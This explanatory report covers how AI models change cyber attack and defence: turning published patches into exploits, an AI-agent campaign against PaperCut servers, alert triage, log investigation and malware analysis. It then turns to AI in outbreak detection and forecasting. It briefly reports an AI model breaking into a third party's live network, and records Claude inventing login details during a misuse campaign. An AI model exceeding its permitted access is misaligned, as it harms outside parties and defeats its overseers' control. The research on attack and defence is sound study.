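The *patch gap* is the time between the publication of a fix, which reveals the flaw to attackers, and its installation on users' machines. For open-source software, the gap often starts before users can install the fix, because the changed code is public before the release that includes it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) found that the median wait for a release was 19 days among the 18 Firefox fixes it studied.

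Developers sometimes fix a flaw in the main copy of the code but not in a released version that people run. The security researcher Roi Nisimi calls these omissions *backport gaps*. According to Bressers (2026) in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, looking for them used to be very hard and is now very easy. Both project owners and attackers can therefore look for them.

A long patch gap used to be less dangerous because turning a fix into an attack took scarce expertise. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 published flaws.

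Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how far models have shortened that time. They gave six Claude models the 18 published Firefox fixes and asked them to reproduce each flaw by writing an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. They then asked for a working exploit. The table shows results for three of the models.

| Model | Flaws reproduced, of 18 | Working exploits |
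|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |

Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in under an hour and all eight in about twelve hours. It also produced eight complete exploits from 21 Windows patches, at about $2,000 each, while none of the other models produced any. These results overstate the threat somewhat. The researchers switched off the models' safeguards and tested the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, without the protections of the full browser. A real attack also has to reach its victims and avoid detection.

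An attacker limited to late-2025 models could thus do little with these fixes, but one with Mythos Preview could exploit nearly half of the flaws they repair before most users had updated. Restricting access to Mythos Preview kept that ability from most attackers for about five months, until the open-weight GLM-5.3 caught up.

Epoch AI then tested GLM-5.3 on the full browser. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) acted as an unsophisticated hacker with only the information available when each version came out. GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. It had 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12. The researchers spent over $100,000 on setup and testing before reaching that price. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing,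 but they do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. They thought Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger at this work, and its weights have since come out.

The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Mozilla had searched Firefox for months with models at least as good as GLM-5.3 but had not fixed this flaw, and using these models had not made up for the patch gap.

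Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but even that may be too slow. If fixes become public at random times and ship in the next weekly release, five in seven will be public for more than two days before release. Two days was the time limit given to GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues advise keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

Open-source projects often put a flaw under embargo, meaning the few people who know about it keep quiet until a fix is ready, but this secrecy is getting harder to maintain. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes the developer Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents found a flaw before its patch was public, even though he knew only roughly what it was about. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Madhavapeddy concludes that projects need to patch and release faster.

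### The PaperCut campaign

In August 2026 an attacker used AI to target hundreds of real organisations through a patch gap. On 27 August the maker of PaperCut, print-management software that many schools and offices run on their own servers, published an advisory about two flaws. GreyNoise, which watches internet attacks through its own network of sensors, traced what one likely Russian-speaking attacker did next.

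On 31 August the attacker started with an empty workspace and broke into the first real victim in just under four hours. The next day hundreds of AI agents took over the work, and in one burst they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By 2 September the attacker had compromised at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Educational institutions ran 204 of those servers.

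The agents used Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, with a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models were months behind the frontier, so the attacker probably did not have, and evidently did not need, one of the best models.

A faster model for the attacker would barely have changed the outcome. About four days passed between the advisory and the first break-in, and the attacker's AI-assisted work took about four hours of that. A model twice as fast would have brought the break-in forward by about two hours. Organisations that had installed an effective fix during those four days would have been safe from this attack whichever model the attacker used.

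Some victims may have patched quickly and still been exposed, because the first fixes were incomplete. By 31 August the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *PaperCut security advisory (AV26-858)* (2026) listed every version before the second emergency patch as affected. The next day, Rapid7 warned in *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) that the second patch did not give full protection either, and that customers needed a third. By 10 September PaperCut (2026) had released versions that had been through its full testing.

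Ordinary precautions limited the damage. The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. GreyNoise attributes part of this to the attacker, who did not follow up every break-in at once, but also concludes that traditional hardening still helps. A commercial web firewall stopped at least one attempt. Some of the networks the attacker took over had unpatched flaws from 2021.

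### A better model or faster installation

For organisations that only use software, this evidence suggests that the task that matters is installing patches. A school running PaperCut could not have repaired the flaws itself, whatever model it had. It could install the patch, take the server off the internet or put a firewall in front of it, none of which needs a frontier model.

Few organisations install patches quickly. Xiao and colleagues give Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service for companies, as a fairly fast example. It takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of a company's devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Alspach (2026) reports in *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* that many companies still take weeks or months to patch. Boards now pay more attention to the problem, and companies have become better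 at deciding which flaws matter, but they still face the same obstacles to fixing them.

When software makers use better models, they can add to the load on users. Suppose an organisation receives 10 security patches a month and takes 30 days to install each one. At any time, its software has about 10 flaws that the public patches reveal. In May, Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, issued a release with over five times as many patches as usual. If all the organisation's suppliers did the same, its software would have 50 such flaws, and to get back to 10 it would have to install each patch within six days.

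The extra flaws existed before the patches, and attackers with good models might have found them anyway, so this is not a reason to leave them unrepaired. Not every published flaw leads to an attack, either. VulnCheck has tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and knows of attacks that used two of them. But it is hard to know in advance which flaws attackers will use, so an organisation that cannot install every patch quickly has to guess.

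The choice of model may matter when defenders predict which flaws attackers will exploit. Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and it rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely targets. Mythos Preview reproduced 13 of those 14 and built a complete exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Such ratings assume human attackers, and a defender could use a strong model to find out which patches are now urgent.

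An older model would be dangerous in that role. Opus 4.5 reproduced 2 of the 18 Firefox flaws, so a defender who took its failures as a sign of safety would have delayed patches for 16 flaws, at least 12 of which Mythos Preview could reproduce. A defender using an older model would do better to ignore its failures and patch internet-facing systems first. Alspach's sources also advise considering how exposed a system is. A flaw behind a firewall rule that already blocks the attack can wait longer than one on a machine with a public address.

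Testing a patch before installing it is a fixed-standard task, so an older model that can run the checks reliably should be good enough. None of the studies of the patch gap has measured how much time using AI here would save. But for users it is a more promising use of AI than searching for flaws, because it shortens the step where they lose the most time.

Software makers have more to gain from a frontier model. They can use one to find flaws before attackers do, check that a fix is complete, and release it in days instead of weeks. PaperCut had to issue three emergency patches because the first two left customers exposed. A model good enough to catch the gaps in the first patch before its release would have helped every customer, including those without AI of their own.

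Industrial controllers and medical devices often cannot be updated quickly, because they have fixed maintenance windows or run software that only the manufacturer may change. Xiao and colleagues expect these machines to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper, and recommend removing whole classes of flaw by rewriting critical parts in programming languages that prevent memory errors. The rewriting takes years, and the machines need a strict firewall until it is done.

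## Detecting and investigating intrusions

Some attackers get in before a vulnerability is patched. In large organisations, a team called the security operations centre watches the network for them. Detection software raises an alert whenever activity on a machine or account matches a rule. Junior analysts close the harmless alerts and pass the rest to more experienced colleagues, who search logs of logins, emails and network connections to work out how an intruder got in and what they reached. These colleagues may also take apart any malware they find. They then respond, for example by disconnecting an infected machine, and write new rules to catch the same attack next time.

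### Sorting alerts

Analysts at a large security operations centre receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless, and an alert they close by mistake may never get a second look. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4.1 triages alerts. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack and gave the model 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from the attack. The model could search the logs before deciding whether to pass each alert on.

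GPT-4.1 missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts in each of five common ways of organising the work. One cause was that it treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. In one set-up, it dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but 30.3 per cent when at least one search returned a record. In another, when asked to review its own decisions, it corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79 new ones.

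The researchers then built a harness in which one agent gathers evidence and proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The harness also requires more evidence for closing an alert than for passing it on. With the same model, the share of attack alerts missed fell to 3.1 per cent.

GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so this result is good evidence that defenders can sort alerts with a model well over a year behind the frontier. They may not need a large model either. Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model small enough for a consumer graphics card, did as well as GPT-4.1 on a subset of 300 alerts. It can run inside a closed network and could save money, since the harness costs about 11 cents an alert with GPT-4.1, or $1,090 for 10,000 alerts. But four other open-weight models did much worse in the same harness, including two with 70 and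 120 billion parameters, so defenders have to test a model on their own alerts before trusting it.

The attack in this test was easy to spot because two kinds of noisy scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. The harness missed all three alerts from another kind of scan and one of the two from an intruder gaining administrator rights, but five alerts are too few to support a conclusion. In a second recording, which included password cracking and data theft, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

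Newer models seem to sort alerts better when the harness stays the same. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compared four models on 135 alerts. GPT-5, from August 2025, almost never mistook a harmless alert for an attack, and the less capable models were consistently worse. However, only 80 of the alerts were harmless. Even a model that got all 80 right could mistake nearly 4 per cent of harmless alerts for attacks over many more alerts, which would be far too high a rate for a real operations centre.

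### One attack in 10,000 alerts

Suppose that one alert in 10,000 comes from a real attack and that a model wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack, so an analyst who opens a flagged alert has about a 1 per cent chance of finding an intruder. In general, if *b* is the share of alerts that come from attacks, *f* the false-positive rate and *r* the recall, the number of false alarms for each attack caught is

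*f* × (1 − *b*) / (*b* × *r*)

Because *b* is so small, the false-positive rate matters far more than recall. The table starts with a model that catches 90 per cent of attacks and varies one factor at a time.

| Change | False alarms per 10,000 alerts | Chance of catching the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90% |
| Better model: recall rises to 99 per cent | 100 | 99% |
| Better model: a tenth of the false positives | 10 | 90% |
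| Better data: rules remove nine in ten harmless alerts first | 10 | 90% |
| Second, independent check of equal quality | 1 | 81% |

A second check removes the most false alarms but also misses more attacks. It removes that many only if it makes different mistakes from the first check. If it repeats half of the first check's false alarms, about 50 false alarms remain. Tsegai and colleagues found that their independent judge overturned 31 wrong decisions and no right ones, while GPT-4.1 did more harm than good when it reviewed its own work.

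The new harness wrongly passed on 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1.2 per cent. In the test, 18 per cent of all alerts came from the attack, and 95 per cent of the alerts the harness passed on were real. If only one alert in 10,000 came from an attack, it would raise about 120 false alarms for each attack alert it caught, and less than 1 per cent of the alerts it passed on would be real. The best of the five simpler set-ups missed 40 per cent of attack alerts, but its scores imply only one false alarm in the whole test. With one attack alert in 10,000, it would raise about 16 false alarms for each one it caught. A centre with few analysts might reasonably prefer it, although a rate based on one false alarm is very uncertain.

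### Searching the logs

Model generations differ more in investigation, which requires following a trail through many records. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) simulated eight real attacks on a fictional company that uses Microsoft's cloud. Models had to query 57 tables of logs to answer 589 questions, such as which account an intruder had used. A right answer earned one point, and a wrong answer earned partial credit if it included steps along the trail.

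| Model | Released | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.338 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.456 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0.582 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.606 |

A defender one year behind the frontier thus scores about twice as high as one two years behind. Better data can close some of that gap. In a second set of runs, GPT-4o scored 0.260 with all the logs and 0.459 when it could search only the alerts that detection software had already raised. This overstates the benefit, because the questions were built from those alerts. Giving GPT-4o three attempts, with worked examples and reflection on earlier failures, raised its score to 0.563, close to that of Opus 4.5. But the harness flagged wrong answers, and a real analyst gets no such feedback.

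In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer) tested newer models on 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack, taken from a public competition run by the software company Splunk. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9 per cent of the points, the open-weight Kimi K3 earned 87.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 earned 81.0 per cent. GLM 4.7 Flash, a small open-weight model, earned 38.4 per cent.

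The competition dates from 2017, and some models had probably seen the answers in training. Opus 4.8 earned 50 per cent without access to the logs. Memorisation explains less of Claude Fable 5's score, which rose from 14.6 per cent without logs or other tools to 88.4 per cent with them. Scores also vary between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91.4 to 78.8 per cent between two runs in July, so the gap between Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 may mean little, but the gap between either of them and GLM 4.7 Flash is too large to dismiss.

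Spending more on a weaker model improved its hacking more than its log analysis. When Kassianik and colleagues raised the spending limit for DeepSeek V4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 a task, its success rate on hacking exercises rose from 76 to 86 per cent. On the log questions, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent. It ran more searches but had often already missed the relevant record. Fort's argument that many cheap readings can replace one good one may therefore apply less to investigations than to finding flaws, where a test can confirm each suspected flaw.

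All these tests start from an alert or a question, and models do far worse when they have to hunt through raw logs without one. The best of five models from 2025 and 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged only 3.8 per cent of the malicious events across 26 attack campaigns. An intruder who triggers no existing rule can therefore escape even a good model, unless someone writes a rule that catches them.

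### Analysing malware

Analysts usually study malware by running it on an isolated machine and reading a report of what it did. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, has 609 multiple-choice questions about such reports and 588 about published accounts of attackers' methods. A model had to pick every correct option and no wrong one. The models, among them GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 23 to 34 per cent of the malware questions right and 43 to 53 per cent of the questions about attackers' methods. Random guessing would score below 2 per cent on either set.

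Larger and newer models tended to do better, but reasoning models did not show the large gains they had made in mathematics and coding. The format of the data mattered about as much as the choice of model. Giving models the text of the attack reports instead of images of the pages raised their scores by 5 to 10 points, while the best and worst models were 10 points apart.

A much longer test shows a sharper difference between generations. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, tested AI models on fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that it had already investigated and that targets software for simulating nuclear weapons. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* republished the team's account. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and three other models failed to analyse the program. At best they mistook it for a rootkit, malware that hides an intruder's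 presence, as most human experts had at first. With Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as assistants, however, a less experienced analyst could do three weeks of expert work in 8 to 10 hours.

SentinelLABS then turned the investigation into eight stages, in which new evidence repeatedly overturned earlier conclusions. GPT-5.5 never got past the first stage, even when it worked for a day or two without interruption. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished all eight in each of three runs. Both models made mistakes, but Sol traced each of its own through the rest of its work and fixed the consequences. SentinelOne's later summary, *AI vs AI* (2026), reports that two of six model families had completed the test.

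This evidence comes from a single program, and human operators guided the runs, but the pattern matches AISI's finding that older and open-weight models fall furthest behind on long tasks. A defender whose model is one year behind the frontier can use it as an assistant on malware like this, but still needs an analyst who can spot its mistakes. A defender whose model is two years behind gets less help. According to SentinelLABS, models first reasoned usefully about this work in September 2024, with OpenAI's o1-preview, and earlier models were too rudimentary for anything but teaching.

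### Writing rules and responding

The evidence is thinnest for the last steps, writing detection rules and responding to incidents. In *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) had models turn reports about attackers into working detection rules, and found that specialised tools for searching those reports significantly improved the results. Deason and colleagues left incident response for future work, partly because the right response depends on the business; disconnecting a server may be sensible in an office but dangerous in a hospital.

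Microsoft's Security Copilot already includes an agent that rereads incidents at tens of thousands of customers and raises new alerts when it finds activity that existing rules missed. According to *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), the agent looks for evidence both for and against each suspicion, and raises no alert if its output fails a check. This is a sensible default given how rare attacks are, but it means the agent can miss one without anyone knowing.

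### Do faster attackers force defenders to keep up?

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) that the defences that stop even the fastest self-spreading attacks do not require AI. Such attacks have existed since the Morris worm of 1988, he says, and he rejects many security vendors' claims that attackers now move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them.

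Speed alone is a weak reason to buy a newer model. Tsegai and colleagues' harness took 12.7 seconds per alert with GPT-4.1, so two copies running in parallel could clear 10,000 alerts in a day. The PaperCut attacker's agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, but the slow part of responding to such an attack is waiting for a person to approve an action. A centre could let the software disconnect machines without approval, but at a false-positive rate of 1.2 per cent it would wrongly disconnect about 120 machines for every 10,000 alerts. A more accurate model could make automatic response tolerable, which is a better reason to buy one.

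The other possible reason is that AI attackers might be harder to spot, but as of March 2026 their attacks set off noticeable alerts and were relatively easy to detect, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as summarised in LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*. The centre also expected AI to scale up attacks on soft targets sooner than on hard ones. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces advice that AISI and the centre have since published on using AI to harden systems and improve threat detection.

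Noise gives the defender many chances. Suppose a model catches 60 per cent of attack alerts, like the best simple set-up in the alert-sorting test. If an attack sets off five alerts and the model judges each independently, it will catch at least one of them 99 per cent of the time. If a careful intruder sets off one alert, the model misses the intruder 40 per cent of the time, while a model with 97 per cent recall misses only 3 per cent. A better model is therefore worth most against quiet attackers. (Alerts from the same attack tend to look alike, so a real model would do somewhat worse than 99 per cent.)

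It is unclear whether AI attackers are still noisy. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten AISI's hardest simulated network (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). But beating a network doesn't prove stealth. AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, had no defenders, so models had no reason to be quiet there. Evidence from real attacks is mixed. The security company Palo Alto Networks studied 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that 12 had reached machines in real use (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*). That count includes only malware that someone has found and linked to AI, so it may miss the best of it.

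Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to Hutchins and calls for defence at machine speed. It cites the Hugging Face incident in July, when an AI model broke into a third party's live network, and reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country in August. These cases show that AI can carry out a real intrusion, but not that the victims would have caught it with a newer model.

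### What the holder of the logs can see

The best-documented early case is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a group that the company believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack.

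Each victim could see only what happened on its own network. Anthropic had the record of what the attackers had asked Claude to do, so it could connect the attacks, watch the thousands of requests, often several a second, and see how much people had contributed. It could also see failures that no victim would have noticed, such as Claude inventing login details or presenting public information as secret. Anthropic used Claude heavily to analyse this data, but its advantage over the victims came from having the data. It spent ten days mapping the campaign, closing accounts and warning the organisations affected.

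This advantage may not last. In an analysis on its *Frontier Red Team* page, Anthropic found that the most dangerous people who misused its models differed from the others in the techniques they asked for. It expects that signal to weaken as agents take over more of the attack. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines leaves the developer no record. The defender then has only the alerts on its own network and whatever other victims share.

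### Organisations at the trailing edge

Many organisations have no operations centre. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call these *trailing-edge organisations*, which depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. Neglecting security may once have been a reasonable gamble for them, because attackers had little to gain from attacking them. Murphy and Stone argue that AI changes this by making each extra attack cheaper, and that copying today's best defenders will not be enough because exploits will also arrive sooner.

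A rough calculation shows how AI could make poorly defended firms worth attacking. The National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full AI attack attempt on a simulated company at about £65. At a made-up success rate of one in 50, each success would cost the attacker £3,250, so a firm that would pay a £10,000 ransom is worth attacking. A human expert with the same success rate who needs 20 hours per attempt at £100 an hour would spend £100,000 per success and leave that firm alone. In March no public model could complete the whole simulated attack, but the cost per attempt is falling.

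A frontier model would do little for such a firm if nobody there could understand its alerts. The British government's open letter, quoted in Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, recommends the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones. These include Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for basic protections, and a free service that warns organisations of possible attacks. A firm that also wants AI to monitor its network can buy it as part of a service such as Microsoft's. The supplier then chooses the model, but the firm still needs someone the supplier can reach when it finds an intruder.

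## Detecting outbreaks and screening DNA orders

An older model should be good enough for detecting outbreaks, because a natural virus does not adapt to the defender's model as an intruder does. Screening DNA orders may require a newer model, because a buyer who wants to make a pathogen may also have improving AI tools.

### Reading news and clinical notes

Health agencies often learn of an outbreak from a local newspaper before any laboratory has confirmed it. Many look for such reports with Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a platform that the World Health Organization (WHO) developed with the European Commission's research centre. EIOS gathers news, social media posts and other public sources, which staff then filter. According to *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, Germany's national public health institute uses EIOS to monitor the media for threats abroad.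 *Public health round-up*, a WHO news column, reports that more than 110 member states and about 30 organisations use the platform.

EIOS has given early warnings without recent AI. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that South Korea's disease control agency used EIOS to find 425 events in 99,945 media articles between June and October 2023. The agency spotted eight of them an average of 20 days before WHO officially listed them. EIOS sorts text with random forests, which combine many simple decision trees, and BERT, a 2018 Google language model, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance*. The 425 events don't show how many outbreaks the agency missed, but much of the 20-day lead probably came simply from reading local news, which an older model can do.

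WHO has since released a version of EIOS with more AI, and newer services use language models throughout. BEACON, at Boston University, uses PandemIQ Llama, an open-weight model trained on 5.7 billion tokens of epidemiological text in 31 languages (Kennedy, 2026, *Sharing open-source use of PandemIQ Llama LLM code*). BEACON collects hundreds of messages a day, according to a Chinese-language report by the Taiwanese health official Sun (2025) on a study visit there. The model extracts the details, rates the source's reliability and scores the severity. Experts confirm each item before publication.

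Expert review catches false reports, but a severity score that is far too low could keep a real outbreak from ever reaching the experts. An editor can fix a mistake in a draft in a few minutes, so older models are safer to use for drafting than for ranking.

Extracting facts from text does not seem to need a frontier model either. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025) combines several open-weight models to extract the disease, country, date, cases and deaths from WHO's outbreak reports. It cites an earlier finding that such a combination matched or beat commercial techniques. *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* compared models' ratings of how likely forum posts about conjunctivitis were to indicate an outbreak. Ratings from Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x22b, both from early 2024, correlated with GPT-4's at 0.93 and 0.82, though this agreement doesn't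 show that the ratings were accurate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in Wuhan. *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms* compares the output of 12 open-weight models with human labels. The models had to find six symptoms, such as diarrhoea and fever, in 1,000 short notes of patients' complaints. They all ran on one workstation because the city's health records are on a network with no internet access. The table gives the F1 scores of six models, each tested with three prompts.

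| Model | Base model released | Best F1 | Worst F1 | Seconds per note at best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3 14B | April 2025 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 11.23 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | April 2025 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 1.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 7.20 |
| Llama 2 Chinese 13B | July 2023 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 1.74 |

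The newer models did much better, but age is not the only explanation. Qwen3's developer trained it on Chinese from the start, while Llama 3.1 is a general multilingual model. For Qwen3 1.7B, changing the prompt made a bigger difference than moving to a model eight times as large. Zhang and colleagues did not test a frontier model, so it is unclear how much one would improve on the score of 0.89.

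Large models are also slower. The Wuhan platform recorded about 168 million outpatient visits in three years, or 153,000 a day. Qwen3 1.7B takes 1.61 seconds a note, so one workstation would need almost three days to read one day's notes with it, and more than six days with Qwen3 8B. A keyword search can first remove most of the irrelevant notes, as Zhang and colleagues' search did, but a larger model would still need more machines.

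### Why counting tolerates mistakes

Outbreak detection often looks for a rise in cases, and a model can make many mistakes on individual notes without hiding a rise. Suppose that *n* of a city's *N* daily patients have diarrhoea, and that a model has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. It will report

*r* × *n* + *f* × (*N* − *n*)

cases. If the true number rises by *m*, the reported number rises by (*r* − *f*) × *m*. With 10,000 patients, 500 true cases, 90 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false-positive rate, the model reports 640 cases. If the true number doubles to 1,000, the model reports 1,080. It has shown a rise of 440 when the true one was 500, which is enough to raise the alarm.

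This works only if the errors stay roughly constant. If doctors start writing their notes differently, or the agency changes its model, the count can jump even when there is no outbreak. An agency that replaces its model should run the old and new ones side by side for a while, so keeping up with the frontier means extra work.

Counting cases does not help with a disease so dangerous that one patient is an emergency. *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs* (Luebbert, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this problem with records from four Nigerian hospitals. The models had to judge whether a patient's illness was viral from the first visit, before most laboratory results were available. Two conventional statistical models trained on the hospitals' own cases were right 79 and 81 per cent of the time. Four open-weight language models, including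 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, did no better than chance when they had only the patient's record.

Examples from earlier cases improved the language models' results, but not enough to match the statistical models. Even when given one statistical model's predictions, the language models were less accurate than those predictions alone. Doctors' first guesses were right 54.8 per cent of the time, though Luebbert and colleagues think this understates their skill. The statistical models did better because they had learned from local cases, with vital signs the strongest predictor. A closed frontier model might do better than the four tested, but a hospital with good records can already get useful predictions without a language model.

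### Forecasting hospital admissions

Once a disease is spreading, hospitals need to know how many beds to prepare. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs forecast hubs, and dozens of teams send them weekly predictions. For COVID-19, each team predicts hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. The CDC combines the predictions into a single forecast, called an ensemble.

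A forecast consists of 23 *quantiles*, each a number that the team thinks admissions will stay below with a given probability. If a team sets the quantile for probability *τ* at *q*, and *y* patients are admitted, the penalty is

- 2*τ*(*y* − *q*) if *y* is above *q*
- 2(1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if *y* is below *q*

The *weighted interval score* is the average of the 23 penalties, so lower is better. For example, if a team gives a 90 per cent chance that admissions will stay below 200, the penalty for that quantile is 10 when 150 patients are admitted and 90 when 250 are. The score penalises both overconfident forecasts and those that are far off.

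*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) examined ten seasons of flu forecasts and found that no type of model was consistently best, while the CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate.

In *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models* (2024), Du, Zhao and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and other universities presented PandemicLLM, an early attempt to forecast with a language model. They turned case counts, state policies and reports on new variants into text, then trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from July 2023, to predict the trend in each US state's COVID-19 hospital admissions on a five-category scale from substantial decrease to substantial increase.

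| Method | Right one week ahead | Right three weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five simpler methods | 47.1% | 37.8% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 55.4% | 45.4% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 56.0% | 46.4% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 57.1% | 48.6% |

Ten times as many parameters improved accuracy by only 1.7 points in one-week forecasts and 3.2 points in three-week forecasts. New information mattered more. When a new variant appeared in October 2022, Du and colleagues added a description of it to the text without retraining the model. This cut one measure of the 13-billion-parameter model's error in three-week forecasts by an average of 28 per cent. The test covered only 16 weeks and did not include the CDC's ensemble. The later journal version, *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models*, covers 19 months.

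### Software that AI writes

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) instead uses a language model to write the forecasting software. The model rewrites a program, ERA runs and scores the result, and a search procedure chooses which version to rewrite next. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) reported that ERA's programs had an average error of 26 on COVID-19 admissions in the 2024/25 season, compared with 29 for the CDC's ensemble. The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, and the paper found the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro only modestly better.

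The comparison was unfair, however. Hospitals often have to correct their first reports, which were all the CDC's teams had when they made their forecasts. Google tested ERA after the season, using the corrected reports. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) grouped the forecasts by how much the latest available figure later changed. A ratio below 1 means ERA had the smaller error.

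| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's error divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where the figures hardly changed, ERA only matched the ensemble. Bracher and Funk conclude that the corrected data explain virtually all of ERA's lead. In the nine cases with the largest corrections, the ensemble's average error was 189 and ERA's was 88. This gap suggests that accurate, timely hospital reports could greatly improve forecasts in weeks when the figures would otherwise need large corrections, whichever model forecasters used.

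Google then entered a revised version in the live competition, where it had the same data as the other teams. The CDC's flu forecasts for February 2026 list Google among the contributing teams. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) found in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that Google's combined programs matched or beat the CDC's ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) throughout the 2025/26 season. Bracher and Funk find this result convincing, though they note that teams' relative performance varies a lot over time.

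An older model may therefore write worse forecasting software. Aygün and colleagues tested this by having five models write software to forecast flu, both with ERA's search and by taking the best of 1,000 separate attempts.

| Model | Error with ERA's search | Error of the best separate attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.07 | 106.55 |
| Mistral Medium | 87.98 | 95.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.56 | 85.03 |
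| GPT-5 | 74.55 | 78.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.70 | 92.39 |

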